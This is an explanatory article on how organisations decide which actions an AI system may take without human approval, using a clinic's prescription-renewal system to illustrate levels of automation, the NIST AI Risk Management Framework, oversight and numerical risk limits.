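# When AI systems may act without human approval in high-stakes settings

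## What it means for an AI system to act without approval

An AI system acts without approval when its action takes effect before any person has authorised it. Hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI in high-stakes work must decide which actions a system may take without approval and which require it. The boundary is the *autonomous action threshold*, and where an organisation sets it depends partly on how much risk it will accept.

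Renewing a prescription is a useful case, since the task is routine and a mistake can still hurt someone. Suppose that a patient takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure and asks her clinic for a new supply. Somebody, or something, has to check that the dose on file is still right, that her last blood test showed healthy kidneys and a normal potassium level (several common blood pressure drugs can upset both), and that no other doctor has since prescribed a medicine that clashes with it. The clinic has an AI system that can read her record. It could use the system in any of these ways:

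- The system advises. It displays a recommendation to renew, with reasons, and the doctor writes the prescription or decides against it.
- The system prepares a renewal for approval. It fills in the complete prescription, which goes to the pharmacy only after the doctor has signed it.
- The system renews under supervision. It sends prescriptions to the pharmacy itself, while a member of staff watches them go out and can stop any of them.
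- The system renews alone. It sends prescriptions with nobody watching, and a doctor checks some or all of them later.

All four may use identical software, but they differ in what happens if the staff do nothing, for example because an emergency has pulled everyone away from their screens. A system that advises or waits for a signature leaves the patient without tablets, while one that renews under supervision or alone sends them whether or not she should have them. The clinic has crossed the autonomous action threshold once the system can act without a response from staff.

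### The basic terms

The clinic in this example is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the developer that built it. The developer can report how the system performed in tests, but the decision about approval falls largely to the deployer because it knows its own patients, the gaps in its records and how many staff are free to carry out checks.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts through software or equipment to achieve a goal. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe its work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task, passes it to a person or stops. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, an ordinary generative assistant might draft a message about scheduling, while an agent could find the eligible patient, verify the required information, contact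 her, offer appointments, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no human involvement unless it flagged a problem. An agent does not need unlimited freedom, and Roberts and Kowalczyk expect most of the near-term value in healthcare to come from tightly bounded agents.

People can oversee such a system at different moments:

- *Approval before action*: a person must authorise each action before it takes effect. Many documents call this "human-in-the-loop".
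- *Supervision during action*: the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, often under the name "human-on-the-loop".
- *Review after action*: a person checks all actions, or a sample, once they have taken effect.

*Risk*, in the usual technical sense, combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. A deployer's *risk tolerance* is the amount of risk it is prepared to bear in pursuit of its objectives. This definition is close to the one in the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which leaves each organisation to set its own level. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards, including human review, have been applied. If a doctor signs every renewal and some wrong ones still get through, those are part of the residual risk, which the clinic has to compare with its tolerance. Tolerance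 can differ between harms within the same task. A clinic might accept an occasional renewal that a careful doctor would have held back for a fresh blood test, but refuse to accept any renewal of a drug to which the patient is allergic.

*Reversibility* is how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo an action. It often changes over time. The clinic can cancel a renewal with a phone call while the tablets are still at the pharmacy, but once the patient has taken them for a week, cancelling can only stop further doses. A check after the action therefore protects her only if it comes soon enough. Roberts and Kowalczyk name referral intake, insurers' prior authorisation and follow-up outreach as sensible early work for agents, partly because many of the actions are reversible and explicit policy can constrain them.

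US federal documents may call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technologies. Some agencies still use both terms, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

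### Why authority belongs to an action in a setting

Whether an AI system is fit to act without approval depends on the action and the setting as well as the model, so a general verdict on the model is of little use to a clinic. The clinic's system may be fit to renew a blood pressure tablet at the current dose but unfit to raise the dose, even though the same model would do both. The same renewal would carry more risk at a second clinic whose records omit whatever the local hospital prescribes, because the system would be checking for clashing medicines with incomplete information.

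An AI system's authority to act without approval must be narrow to be workable. For example, it might let the system renew prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list, at the current dose, for adults with a recent blood test and a complete medication record, and require it to send every other request to a doctor.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give this idea a more general form. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat that as a choice which developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A weaker one can reasonably run by itself on a simple, well-defined task. (They go on to propose a scale of autonomy built on the role the user plays.)

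They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which in practice depends heavily on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency but low autonomy. In the clinic, a program that can only resend an existing prescription might run unattended, while an agent that can also order tests, message patients and change doses might need a signature at every step. A deployer uneasy about the second agent can require more approvals or take tools away. Removing its ability to change doses prevents it from making a wrong change, without using the doctor's time to check for one.

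Capability still matters. No clinic should let a system that often misreads patient records renew prescriptions, and Feng and colleagues accept that an agent's capabilities may influence its autonomy. Good test results are a reason to consider granting authority, but they do not settle what a person should still approve. Research on trust and reliance supports this. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reviews that research and reports that features of the person, the AI and the decision all affect when reliance is appropriate, and that no single arrangement suits every setting.

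### Ten levels of automation

The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than today's AI. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and its best-known source is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviews how a distant operator could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and focuses particularly on machines that could do part of the work themselves. Researchers at Sheridan and Verplank's MIT laboratory were then building one such arm, which an operator could supervise during action. The operator could program it to take a nut off a bolt, start the program and watch, and could take over at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

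Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of control, from full human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated them in a compact form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The left-hand columns below paraphrase that version, and the last column applies it to the clinic.

| Level | What the computer does | In a prescription renewal |
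|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The doctor reads the record and writes the prescription |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists renewal, a new dose, a blood test, an appointment and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only renewal and a blood test |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends renewal at the current dose |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The prescription goes out when the doctor signs |
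| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The prescription goes out after a set delay unless the doctor stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The prescription goes out and a notice reaches the doctor |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The doctor learns of the renewal by looking it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The doctor receives notice only of renewals that the system selects |
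| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nobody at the clinic takes part |

The autonomous action threshold falls between levels 5 and 6. Both levels show the doctor a proposed prescription renewal and a button, and the screens can differ by only one line of small print. If the doctor doesn't read the request, a level 6 system sends the renewal to the pharmacy anyway, while a level 5 system waits for approval.

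The upper levels differ mainly in who learns what the system did, and some later versions of the scale drop these distinctions. PetroWiki, an online encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, gives a revised scale of eight steps, in which the computer at the upper levels either acts and informs the person or does everything autonomously. The lost distinctions matter for a clinic because at level 9 of the original scale, the system chooses which renewals the doctor hears about. If it wrongly treats a renewal as ordinary, nobody will look at it.

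The scale is a limited guide to oversight. It shows whether a person is notified, but not whether she reads the notice, can judge the case from what she sees, or can still reverse the action. It also has no exact place for the clinic's fourth arrangement, in which a doctor checks a sample afterwards. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

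### Four stages of a task

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. The 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The clinic's system might collect the patient's pharmacy history and blood results, compare them and flag any conflicts without human help. If the doctor then decides and writes the prescription herself, the first two stages are highly automated and the last two hardly at all. Another clinic could do the opposite, with a nurse taking the details over the telephone and typing them in before the software decides on the renewal and sends it. At a third, the doctor may make every decision while software transmits the prescription, updates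 the medication list and messages the patient. Asking whether these clinics use "autonomous AI" would produce confusing answers because each one automates different stages.

The division also exposes a weakness in approval before action. Suppose the system fails to retrieve a blood result showing dangerously high potassium. The doctor sees nothing alarming in the summary and signs. She has approved the decision, but the error happened while the system was gathering information, and she can catch it only by going back to the full record, which is the work the system was supposed to save her. A deployer that relies on her signature therefore has to check what information she sees before she signs.

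Agents go through these stages repeatedly. The agent in the colonoscopy example gathers information, decides and acts when it selects the patient, again when it contacts her, and again when it books the appointment. If the deployer requires approval only for the booking, the agent will already have messaged a patient, possibly the wrong one. The deployer therefore has to set the threshold at particular steps in the sequence.

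Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a way to choose how much to automate. They judge a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. They warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, a doctor who was good at writing prescriptions may not be good at checking a machine's.

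### What approval costs, and what its absence costs

Every approval takes a clinician's time and makes the patient wait. If a patient requests a renewal on Friday evening and nobody signs it until Monday, she may miss several doses. The check may also catch few errors, because a doctor with a long queue of renewals, nearly all of them correct, can start signing without really looking. The clinic then gets little protection in return for the delay and expense.

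Removing approval lets a system's errors take effect, and the system can repeat an error much faster than a person can. If the software misreads one laboratory's potassium results, it may misread them for every patient whose blood went to that laboratory. Supervision does not easily replace approval. Roberts and Kowalczyk point out that an agent acts faster than anyone can watch, so people have to supervise it through the record of what it did. That record helps staff find out what went wrong and prevent the next case, but it can't help a patient who has already taken the tablets.

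It can also be unclear who is responsible for an error when no one approved the action. Roberts and Kowalczyk, who both work for health software companies, give the example of an agent that submits requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement to pay for a treatment. The work exhausts staff and delays care, so the case for automating it is strong. But they ask who is responsible for a refusal that arrives a week after a submission nobody reviewed, and whether the care team will hear of it in time to act. They also cite an evaluation of agents on similarly long healthcare workflows. The agents completed the whole task only a fraction of the time, even with the necessary tools, policies and data, and did worse when they had to repeat it. This is a reason for caution about letting agents take many steps in a row without approval. It is a weaker reason against a single, narrow action,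 such as renewing one tablet at an unchanged dose, where the clinic must also consider that the patient could run out while waiting for a signature.

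## How the NIST framework connects risk tolerance to human oversight

A clinic that must weigh wrong prescriptions against late ones can use the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023, to decide which renewals need a doctor's signature. The framework does not set the rule itself. The clinic decides how much risk it will accept, works out what could go wrong, measures the risk that remains after safeguards, including human oversight, and deploys the system only if that risk is within its limit.

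### A voluntary framework with four functions

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the framework. NIST develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate the organisations that use them. The framework is voluntary and covers every sector.

In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, the work falls under four functions:

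- *Govern* sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture in which staff take risk seriously.
- *Map* establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm.
- *Measure* tests the system and tracks its risks.
- *Manage* covers what to do about those risks, including whether to deploy the system at all.

The functions contain 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome in a sentence or two. The full text of Map 1.5, for example, is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern, move on to Map, and then go back and forth between the functions as they learn more. It does not intend the subcategories as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

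The framework's companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

### Who sets the tolerance, and when to stop

In Part 1 of the framework, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance because acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. Organisations also have different priorities and resources, and their tolerances are likely to change as systems, policies and norms do. A rural clinic whose patients wait a week for a doctor might reasonably accept more risk from automatic renewals than a city clinic with a pharmacist on site, because waiting does more harm at the rural clinic.

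NIST tells organisations such as the clinic to follow any regulations and professional guidelines that already apply to risk in their field. Where none exist, they should define a "reasonable" risk tolerance, though Part 1 does not explain "reasonable" further. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. For example, a doctor who rechecks every routine prescription renewal has less time for patients whose kidneys are failing.

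NIST says that development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently ..." when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. If the renewal system began sending tablets to patients with dangerously high potassium, the clinic should switch it off, and it would need staff ready to take over the queue so that other patients did not run out. NIST's examples are all extreme, so they give little help with the more common question of whether a system that occasionally makes a moderate mistake should need a signature.

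Measuring the risk can be as hard as choosing the limit. NIST notes that developers and deployers may use different risk metrics, and that laboratory results may not match results in operation. For example, a developer might report how often its system agreed with doctors on test records, but the clinic cannot use that figure to calculate what it wants to know, which is how many of its own patients would receive a harmful prescription renewal. A system that replaces human work also needs a human baseline, which is difficult to construct because people and AI perform tasks differently. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts while problems in specifying risk tolerance remain unresolved.

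### The prescription system, step by step

Suppose the clinic wants its system to renew prescriptions for certain blood pressure tablets without human approval. Nine of the subcategories cover most of that decision, and each produces something that a later step uses. The clinic's figures are illustrative.

Under **Govern 1.3**, the clinic writes a procedure for rating how much risk management each of its AI systems needs. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page for this function, describes a typical method, which is to estimate how bad an impact would be and how likely it is, multiply or otherwise combine the two, and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. Software that sends appointment reminders might be rated green and the renewal system red. The rating determines how much testing and documentation the clinic requires in the later steps.

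Under **Govern 3.2**, the clinic records who oversees the system and what each person does. One doctor handles the requests the system passes on, a pharmacist reviews completed renewals, and a clinical safety lead can shut the system down. NIST recommends distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use it. That can be difficult at a small clinic, where the doctor whose time the system saves may also be the only person qualified to check it. The clinic will assign specific checks to these people under Map 3.5.

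Under Map 1.5, the clinic's leaders state how much risk they will accept. They might allow at most one seriously harmful renewal in every 10,000, and none of a drug to which the patient's record shows an allergy. The NIST Playbook advises setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system, or will withdraw it early. The decision should take account of feedback from the people affected but remain independent of anyone's financial or reputational interests, so the money the clinic hopes to save on doctors' time should not affect the limit. At Measure 2.6, the clinic will compare its test results with this limit.

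Under Map 3.2, the clinic lists the consequences of the system's possible errors, including those that are hard to express in money. Wrongly renewing a prescription could injure a patient, and wrongly withholding a renewal could make her miss doses. Some errors would only cause an extra appointment. The clinic uses this list to decide which errors are "seriously harmful" under its risk tolerance, and the testers have to count those errors.

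Under **Map 3.3**, the clinic sets the scope within which the system may operate, here routine renewals of listed drugs for adults with up-to-date records. If the previous step showed that most of the serious harm would fall on patients with kidney disease, the clinic can exclude them. The scope also determines which patients the testers should include, since results from young adults would be weak evidence about a system that mostly serves people over seventy.

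Under Map 3.5, which covers human oversight, the clinic writes down its proposed autonomous action threshold. This sets out which renewals can go to the pharmacy without approval, which must wait for a signature, and how soon the pharmacist will review those already sent. The Playbook entry, which myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5* reproduces, describes a move from systems that support human decisions towards automated decisions with limited human input. The subcategory also calls for the clinic to assess its oversight arrangements, for instance by finding out whether the pharmacist can see the patient's full record and has time to read it. The system and its human checks are then tested together.

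Under Measure 2.6, the clinic must show that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when it meets cases beyond its knowledge. Suppose tests find that the system would send two seriously harmful renewals in every 10,000. If it acts alone, it exceeds the clinic's limit of one. If a doctor has to approve each renewal and stops half of the harmful ones, one in 10,000 gets through, which meets the limit. Human approval can therefore determine whether the same software is within the tolerance. Narrowing the system's scope might also reduce the risk enough for it to act alone.

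Measure 2.6 also covers how quickly people respond to failures. In a system that renews 40 prescriptions an hour, a fault affecting every renewal would reach 120 patients if staff took three hours to notice it. The clinic's leaders need this figure as well as the average error rate, because a single fault could do a lot of damage before anyone calculated an average.

Under Manage 1.1, the clinic decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. NIST's *Manage*, the corresponding Playbook page, recommends formally weighing risks against benefits and notes that AI may not be the right solution for a given task. A system can meet the clinic's risk tolerance and still not be worth deploying if it saves nobody any time. The clinic should put its decision in writing and specify which renewals the system may handle alone. For example, it could let the system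 act alone on two low-risk drugs while doctors approve the rest.

Under Manage 2.4, the clinic needs a way to override, disconnect or deactivate the system when it departs from its intended use, and staff who know that this is their job. The clinic writes a shutdown procedure, a rota of staff who can use it and instructions for handling requests still in the queue. Monitoring after deployment provides the evidence for using the procedure. After a shutdown, the clinic would revisit its earlier documents, perhaps to remove a drug from the system's scope or to require the doctor's signature again.

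### What NIST recommends for oversight

The Playbook discusses oversight under several subcategories and links it to risk tolerance most directly under Map 1.5. There, NIST recommends setting tolerance levels for AI systems and allocating appropriate oversight resources to each level. Under Manage 1.2, it recommends more oversight for systems with lower risk tolerances. If the clinic accepted very few harmful errors from the renewal system, this guidance would strongly support giving the pharmacist time to oversee it.

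The Playbook uses the word "tolerance" less carefully elsewhere. Under Govern 1.3, NIST describes risk tolerances as ranging from negligible (almost no risk) to critical (irredeemable losses are possible). Those labels describe how much risk a system presents, not how much risk an organisation will accept, and under Map 1.5 NIST uses them for levels of risk. A clinic that followed the Govern page literally could rate its renewal system "critical" and believe it had stated a tolerance, but it would still have nothing to compare its test results with.

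NIST recommends proficiency standards and training for the people who operate AI systems and those who oversee them. At the clinic, a standard might require reviewers to know which drugs raise potassium and where to find prescriptions from the local hospital. NIST also suggests documenting how much human involvement is appropriate in decisions that use AI. The clinic should give patients a way to contest the system's decisions and to opt out of its use. A patient could then ask for a doctor to handle her renewals even if the system was allowed to handle them.

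Appendix C of the framework describes a range of arrangements between humans and AI, from fully manual to fully autonomous. An AI system may make a decision itself, defer to a human expert or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST says that some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight, while others may specifically require it. It does not say how to tell which systems need oversight, and this is much harder to judge for prescription renewals than for video compression.

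Appendix C also notes that adding a person does not always improve results. In some tasks, such as perceptual judgements, the AI can amplify human biases, leading the two together to make more biased decisions than either would alone. People and AI can also complement each other and perform better together if the organisation takes these differences into account. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a doctor's approval reduces risk just because it adds a second opinion.

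The Playbook defines these arrangements more narrowly than Appendix C does. Under Govern 3.2, NIST describes "human-AI configurations" as arrangements in which an organisation explicitly treats AI systems as members of primarily human teams, and recommends defining them in relation to risk tolerance. A program that renews prescriptions at night, with no staff present, does not fit that description well, yet it is the arrangement for which the clinic most needs to state its tolerance. The broader range in Appendix C is therefore a better guide.

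### What the framework leaves blank

The NIST framework gives no numerical risk tolerance for any activity, so the clinic set its own limit of one harmful renewal in 10,000. It could have set the limit at one in 100 and still completed every step, with nearly the same documentation.

The framework also does not list actions that need human approval. Most of its subcategories concern the AI system as a whole, and the Playbook's fullest approach is to assign each model a risk level. A single level is a problem for a clinic whose agent can renew prescriptions, change doses and message patients. If the clinic rates the agent by its most dangerous action, it may require a signature for every appointment reminder, but if it rates the agent by its routine work, a dose change may go out unchecked. The clinic can use Map 3.3 to limit the agent's scope, but it has to divide the work into separate actions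 and rank them itself. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has given its examiners illustrative risk tiers for this purpose.

The framework's most serious omission is a test of whether human oversight works. NIST tells organisations to assess their oversight processes (Map 3.5) and the effectiveness of their existing controls (Measure 1.2), but it gives no method for doing so and no standard that a reviewer must meet. This undermines the comparison in Measure 2.6, because an organisation that relies on human approval cannot calculate its residual risk without knowing how many errors its reviewers stop.

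Suppose a different system would send ten harmful renewals in every 10,000, and the clinic assumes that its doctors will stop 95% of them. It calculates a residual risk of 0.5 in 10,000, which is within its limit of one. If the doctors are busy and stop only 10%, nine harmful renewals get through. The clinic would then be at nine times its own limit, even though it had followed the framework's wording as it understood it. NIST was aware of doubts about human oversight, since the Playbook's reading list for Govern 3.2 includes Ben Green's 2022 article on the flaws of policies that require such oversight of government algorithms.

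Some deployers have written their own rules to fill these gaps. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) links its requirements to the NIST functions and sets a test for reviewers. Before they release anything produced with AI, they should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". For repetitive work, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Higher-risk uses need a more detailed account of the risks and of the human review.

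Oregon's rule is much easier to apply than a subcategory of the NIST framework, and it makes clear who is responsible for a mistake. But it does not establish whether the reviewer would notice one, since a tired doctor can misread a prescription and still sincerely accept responsibility for it.

### The dispute over a framework without numbers

One criticism of the NIST framework is that it gives no numbers and so permits any threshold. Two clinics could buy the same renewal software, set limits that differ by a factor of a hundred, and both report that they follow the framework. Their patients could not easily discover the difference. The organisation that decides how much human review is enough also pays for that review, so it has a financial reason to require little.

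*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, similarly objects that the companies developing the most advanced models decide for themselves how much protection is enough, too often with their profits in mind. It contrasts them with nuclear facilities, which are sorted into hazard categories that each have required safeguards. Under the proposal, NIST would work with national laboratories and other federal agencies to publish hazard levels for AI within six months, and independent examiners would check that companies had the matching safeguards. The proposal is concerned with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so its hazard levels would do little for a clinic that renews prescriptions, but its objection to self-assessment still applies there.

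NIST states in Part 1 that risk tolerance depends on the use. A limit of one error in 10,000 would be needlessly strict for appointment reminders but recklessly loose for setting doses of a drug that can kill if the amount is wrong. Banks and hospitals also count different things as harm. A universal limit would either block harmless uses or be too loose to protect anyone.

NIST expects organisations and sectors to adapt the framework. In slides for a NIST presentation, Dunietz describes this at different scales, including one bank's use of facial recognition when signing up customers and a "profile" for all financial lending. NIST has taken the same approach to testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method NIST released in August for organisations to build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests.

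This reply defeats the case for a single number, but the critics do not need one. The frontier proposal calls for a scale with different safeguards at each level, and other safety fields set numerical limits for particular hazards. A healthcare profile could do the same for one class of actions, such as renewing low-risk drugs at an unchanged dose, without affecting banks or even other parts of healthcare like surgery. If each organisation designs its own tests, two clinics may also count harmful renewals differently and be unable to compare their results.

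The criticism is too strong in one respect. A clinic that follows the framework in good faith must obey the law, choose a reasonable tolerance, write it down and stop if severe harm occurs. Leaders who would accept a loose limit if it went unstated may hesitate to sign a document that allows "one seriously harmful renewal in 100". But they have little reason to hesitate if nobody outside the clinic will see the document. The Playbook recommends having a policy on public disclosure of risk management material, but lets the clinic decide what the policy is.

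### Changes since 2023

In July 2024, NIST added a Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile identifies 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions, matched to the framework's subcategories. One of the risks, "human-AI configuration", includes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. For example, a fluent AI-written summary of a patient's record may persuade a doctor even when it is wrong. The profile also suggests setting minimum performance thresholds as part of the decision to deploy a system, though the organisation still has to choose them.

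In February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage standards for secure agents that can work with one another. It had also asked for public comments on securing agents, which Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarises. Many respondents, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, want each agent to have a verifiable identity, authority limited to specified tasks, and a way to revoke that authority at machine speed. Respondents also said that relying on a model to refuse malicious instructions is not an adequate control.

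Such measures would help a clinic enforce the decisions it makes under the framework. An agent's credentials could let it renew a listed drug but not change a dose, even if someone persuaded it to try. Revoking those credentials quickly would make the shutdown procedure in Manage 2.4 more effective, since an agent can send many prescriptions before staff reach someone who can stop it. The clinic would still have to decide which permissions to grant.

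On 9 December, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0, and asked for public comment. The announcement's illustration still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

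## Turning risk tolerance into a measurable limit

A clinic can use its risk tolerance to decide which renewals need approval only if its staff can check whether the system stays within it. NIST prescribes no tolerance for AI, but its cybersecurity guidance shows how to make one measurable. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes an approach to enterprise risk management (ERM) in which senior leaders state a *risk appetite*, a broad description of the risk they will accept, and managers turn it into specific tolerances. In one example, a retailer's leaders want as little disruption as possible to its customer-facing websites, so managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers.

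Leaders who say that automatic renewals must be "very safe" have stated a risk appetite. They can turn it into a number by borrowing from fields that have set numerical risk limits for decades.

### How older fields state acceptable risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, developed its approach for nuclear power stations and then extended it to other hazards. The general version, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, dates from 2001 and has three bands:

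- *Unacceptable* risks are too high whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, this band starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. For workers it starts at 1 in 1,000.
- *Tolerable* risks are ones that people will bear for the sake of a benefit, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.
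- *Broadly acceptable* risks fall below about 1 in a million a year. HSE usually asks for no further reduction unless a reasonably practicable measure is available.

Being under the upper limit is not enough in the middle band. A clinic that meets its own limit but could cheaply halve its errors by importing the local hospital's prescribing records should therefore import them.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438. HSE has also said that the limits for nuclear risk do not apply unchanged to every industry. A clinic can't copy them, because they are limits on deaths per person per year. The clinic needs a limit on errors per renewal, and most of those errors kill nobody.

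Aviation ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, a failure that significantly reduces safety margins should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure, with multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion.

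The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall aim was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion flight hours. A deployer can likewise start with the total harm it will tolerate and work out the errors it can allow.

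Medical device makers have more freedom. They follow ISO 14971, an international standard published unchanged in the US as AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). It requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, distinguishes criteria for individual risks, which show where a device needs further safeguards, from criteria for the overall residual risk, which determine whether it can go on sale. The manufacturer also weighs the residual risk against the medical benefit, and an expert quoted by Criterion Edge says this comparison should rest on objective evidence, not only on theory.

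ISO 14971 does not cover a clinician's decision to use a device in a particular procedure, so the clinic still has to set its own limit. In June, ISO (2026) published a supplement on machine learning that excludes large language models and generative AI. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF says this exclusion is hard to apply because those models are also machine learning. NSF adds that the supplement mentions topics such as sample sizes and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance without developing them.

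The fields also differ in who sets the limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that in aviation the regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can answer "How safe is safe enough?" for AI until society has accepted some trade-off between risk and benefit. No such agreement exists for prescription renewals, so a clinic that sets its own limit should at least be able to show patients how it chose it.

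### Deriving a limit for prescription renewals

Suppose that a group of clinics uses the system for 100,000 renewals a year. Its leaders will tolerate one serious harm a year from wrong renewals, and its doctors estimate that one wrong renewal in 50 causes serious harm. At most 50 renewals a year may then be wrong, which is an error rate of 0.05%:

maximum error rate = serious harms tolerated ÷ (renewals × share of wrong renewals that cause serious harm)

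= 1 ÷ (100,000 × 1/50) = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The inputs are close to those that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm a patient and how many patients are exposed.

The limit applies to renewals that reach the pharmacy, after any human check. If the system acts alone, its error rate has to be 0.05% or lower. A higher rate is acceptable only if the group has evidence that its doctors stop enough errors to meet the limit. In aviation, the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a fault should verify that they will recognise the warning and can respond in time.

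The limit moves a long way when the volume or the severity changes, even though the leaders still tolerate only one serious harm a year:

| Renewals a year | Wrong renewals that cause serious harm | Wrong renewals allowed | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.01% |
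| 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 500 | 0.5% |

A fixed limit on the error rate allows more harm as use grows. If the group keeps its limit at 0.05% but expands to a million renewals a year, it allows 500 wrong renewals and ten serious harms annually. The single clinic's earlier limit of one seriously harmful renewal in 10,000 has the same weakness, since it would allow ten serious harms a year at 100,000 annual renewals.

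Some growth in the total number of serious harms may be reasonable. If two clinic groups merge, twice as many patients benefit from the system and none of them faces a higher risk than before. But HSE notes that a low average risk to individuals can still add up to a total that the public will not accept. A deployer should therefore set both a maximum error rate and a maximum number of serious harms a year, and require its leaders to decide again before growth pushes the total over the maximum.

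One serious harm a year is also a long-run average. If harms occur independently, a system exactly at the limit will cause none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. A year without an injury is therefore weak evidence that the system meets the limit, and the group has to count wrong renewals as well as injured patients. (How many cases it must check is a separate calculation.)

If the system exceeds the limit, NIST's cybersecurity guidance would let the group abandon the use or add safeguards, which here might mean a narrower scope or a doctor's approval. NIST also allows managers to revisit the tolerance. That is sometimes right, but a limit gives little protection if managers can relax it whenever a system fails. The leaders who set the tolerance should have to approve any change and record a reason other than the failed test.

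### Choosing what to compare the system with

The 0.05% limit is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on how well anyone else does the job. The group could instead ask whether the system does better than its doctors. *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)* (Salema, Bell and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in about 5% of prescriptions in English general practices. For repeat prescriptions, which clinicians issue without a consultation, *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies* gives a rate of 4.9%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that doctors would get about 5,000 of the group's 100,000 renewals wrong. A system with a 0.5% error rate would fail the absolute limit but make about a tenth as many mistakes as the doctors.

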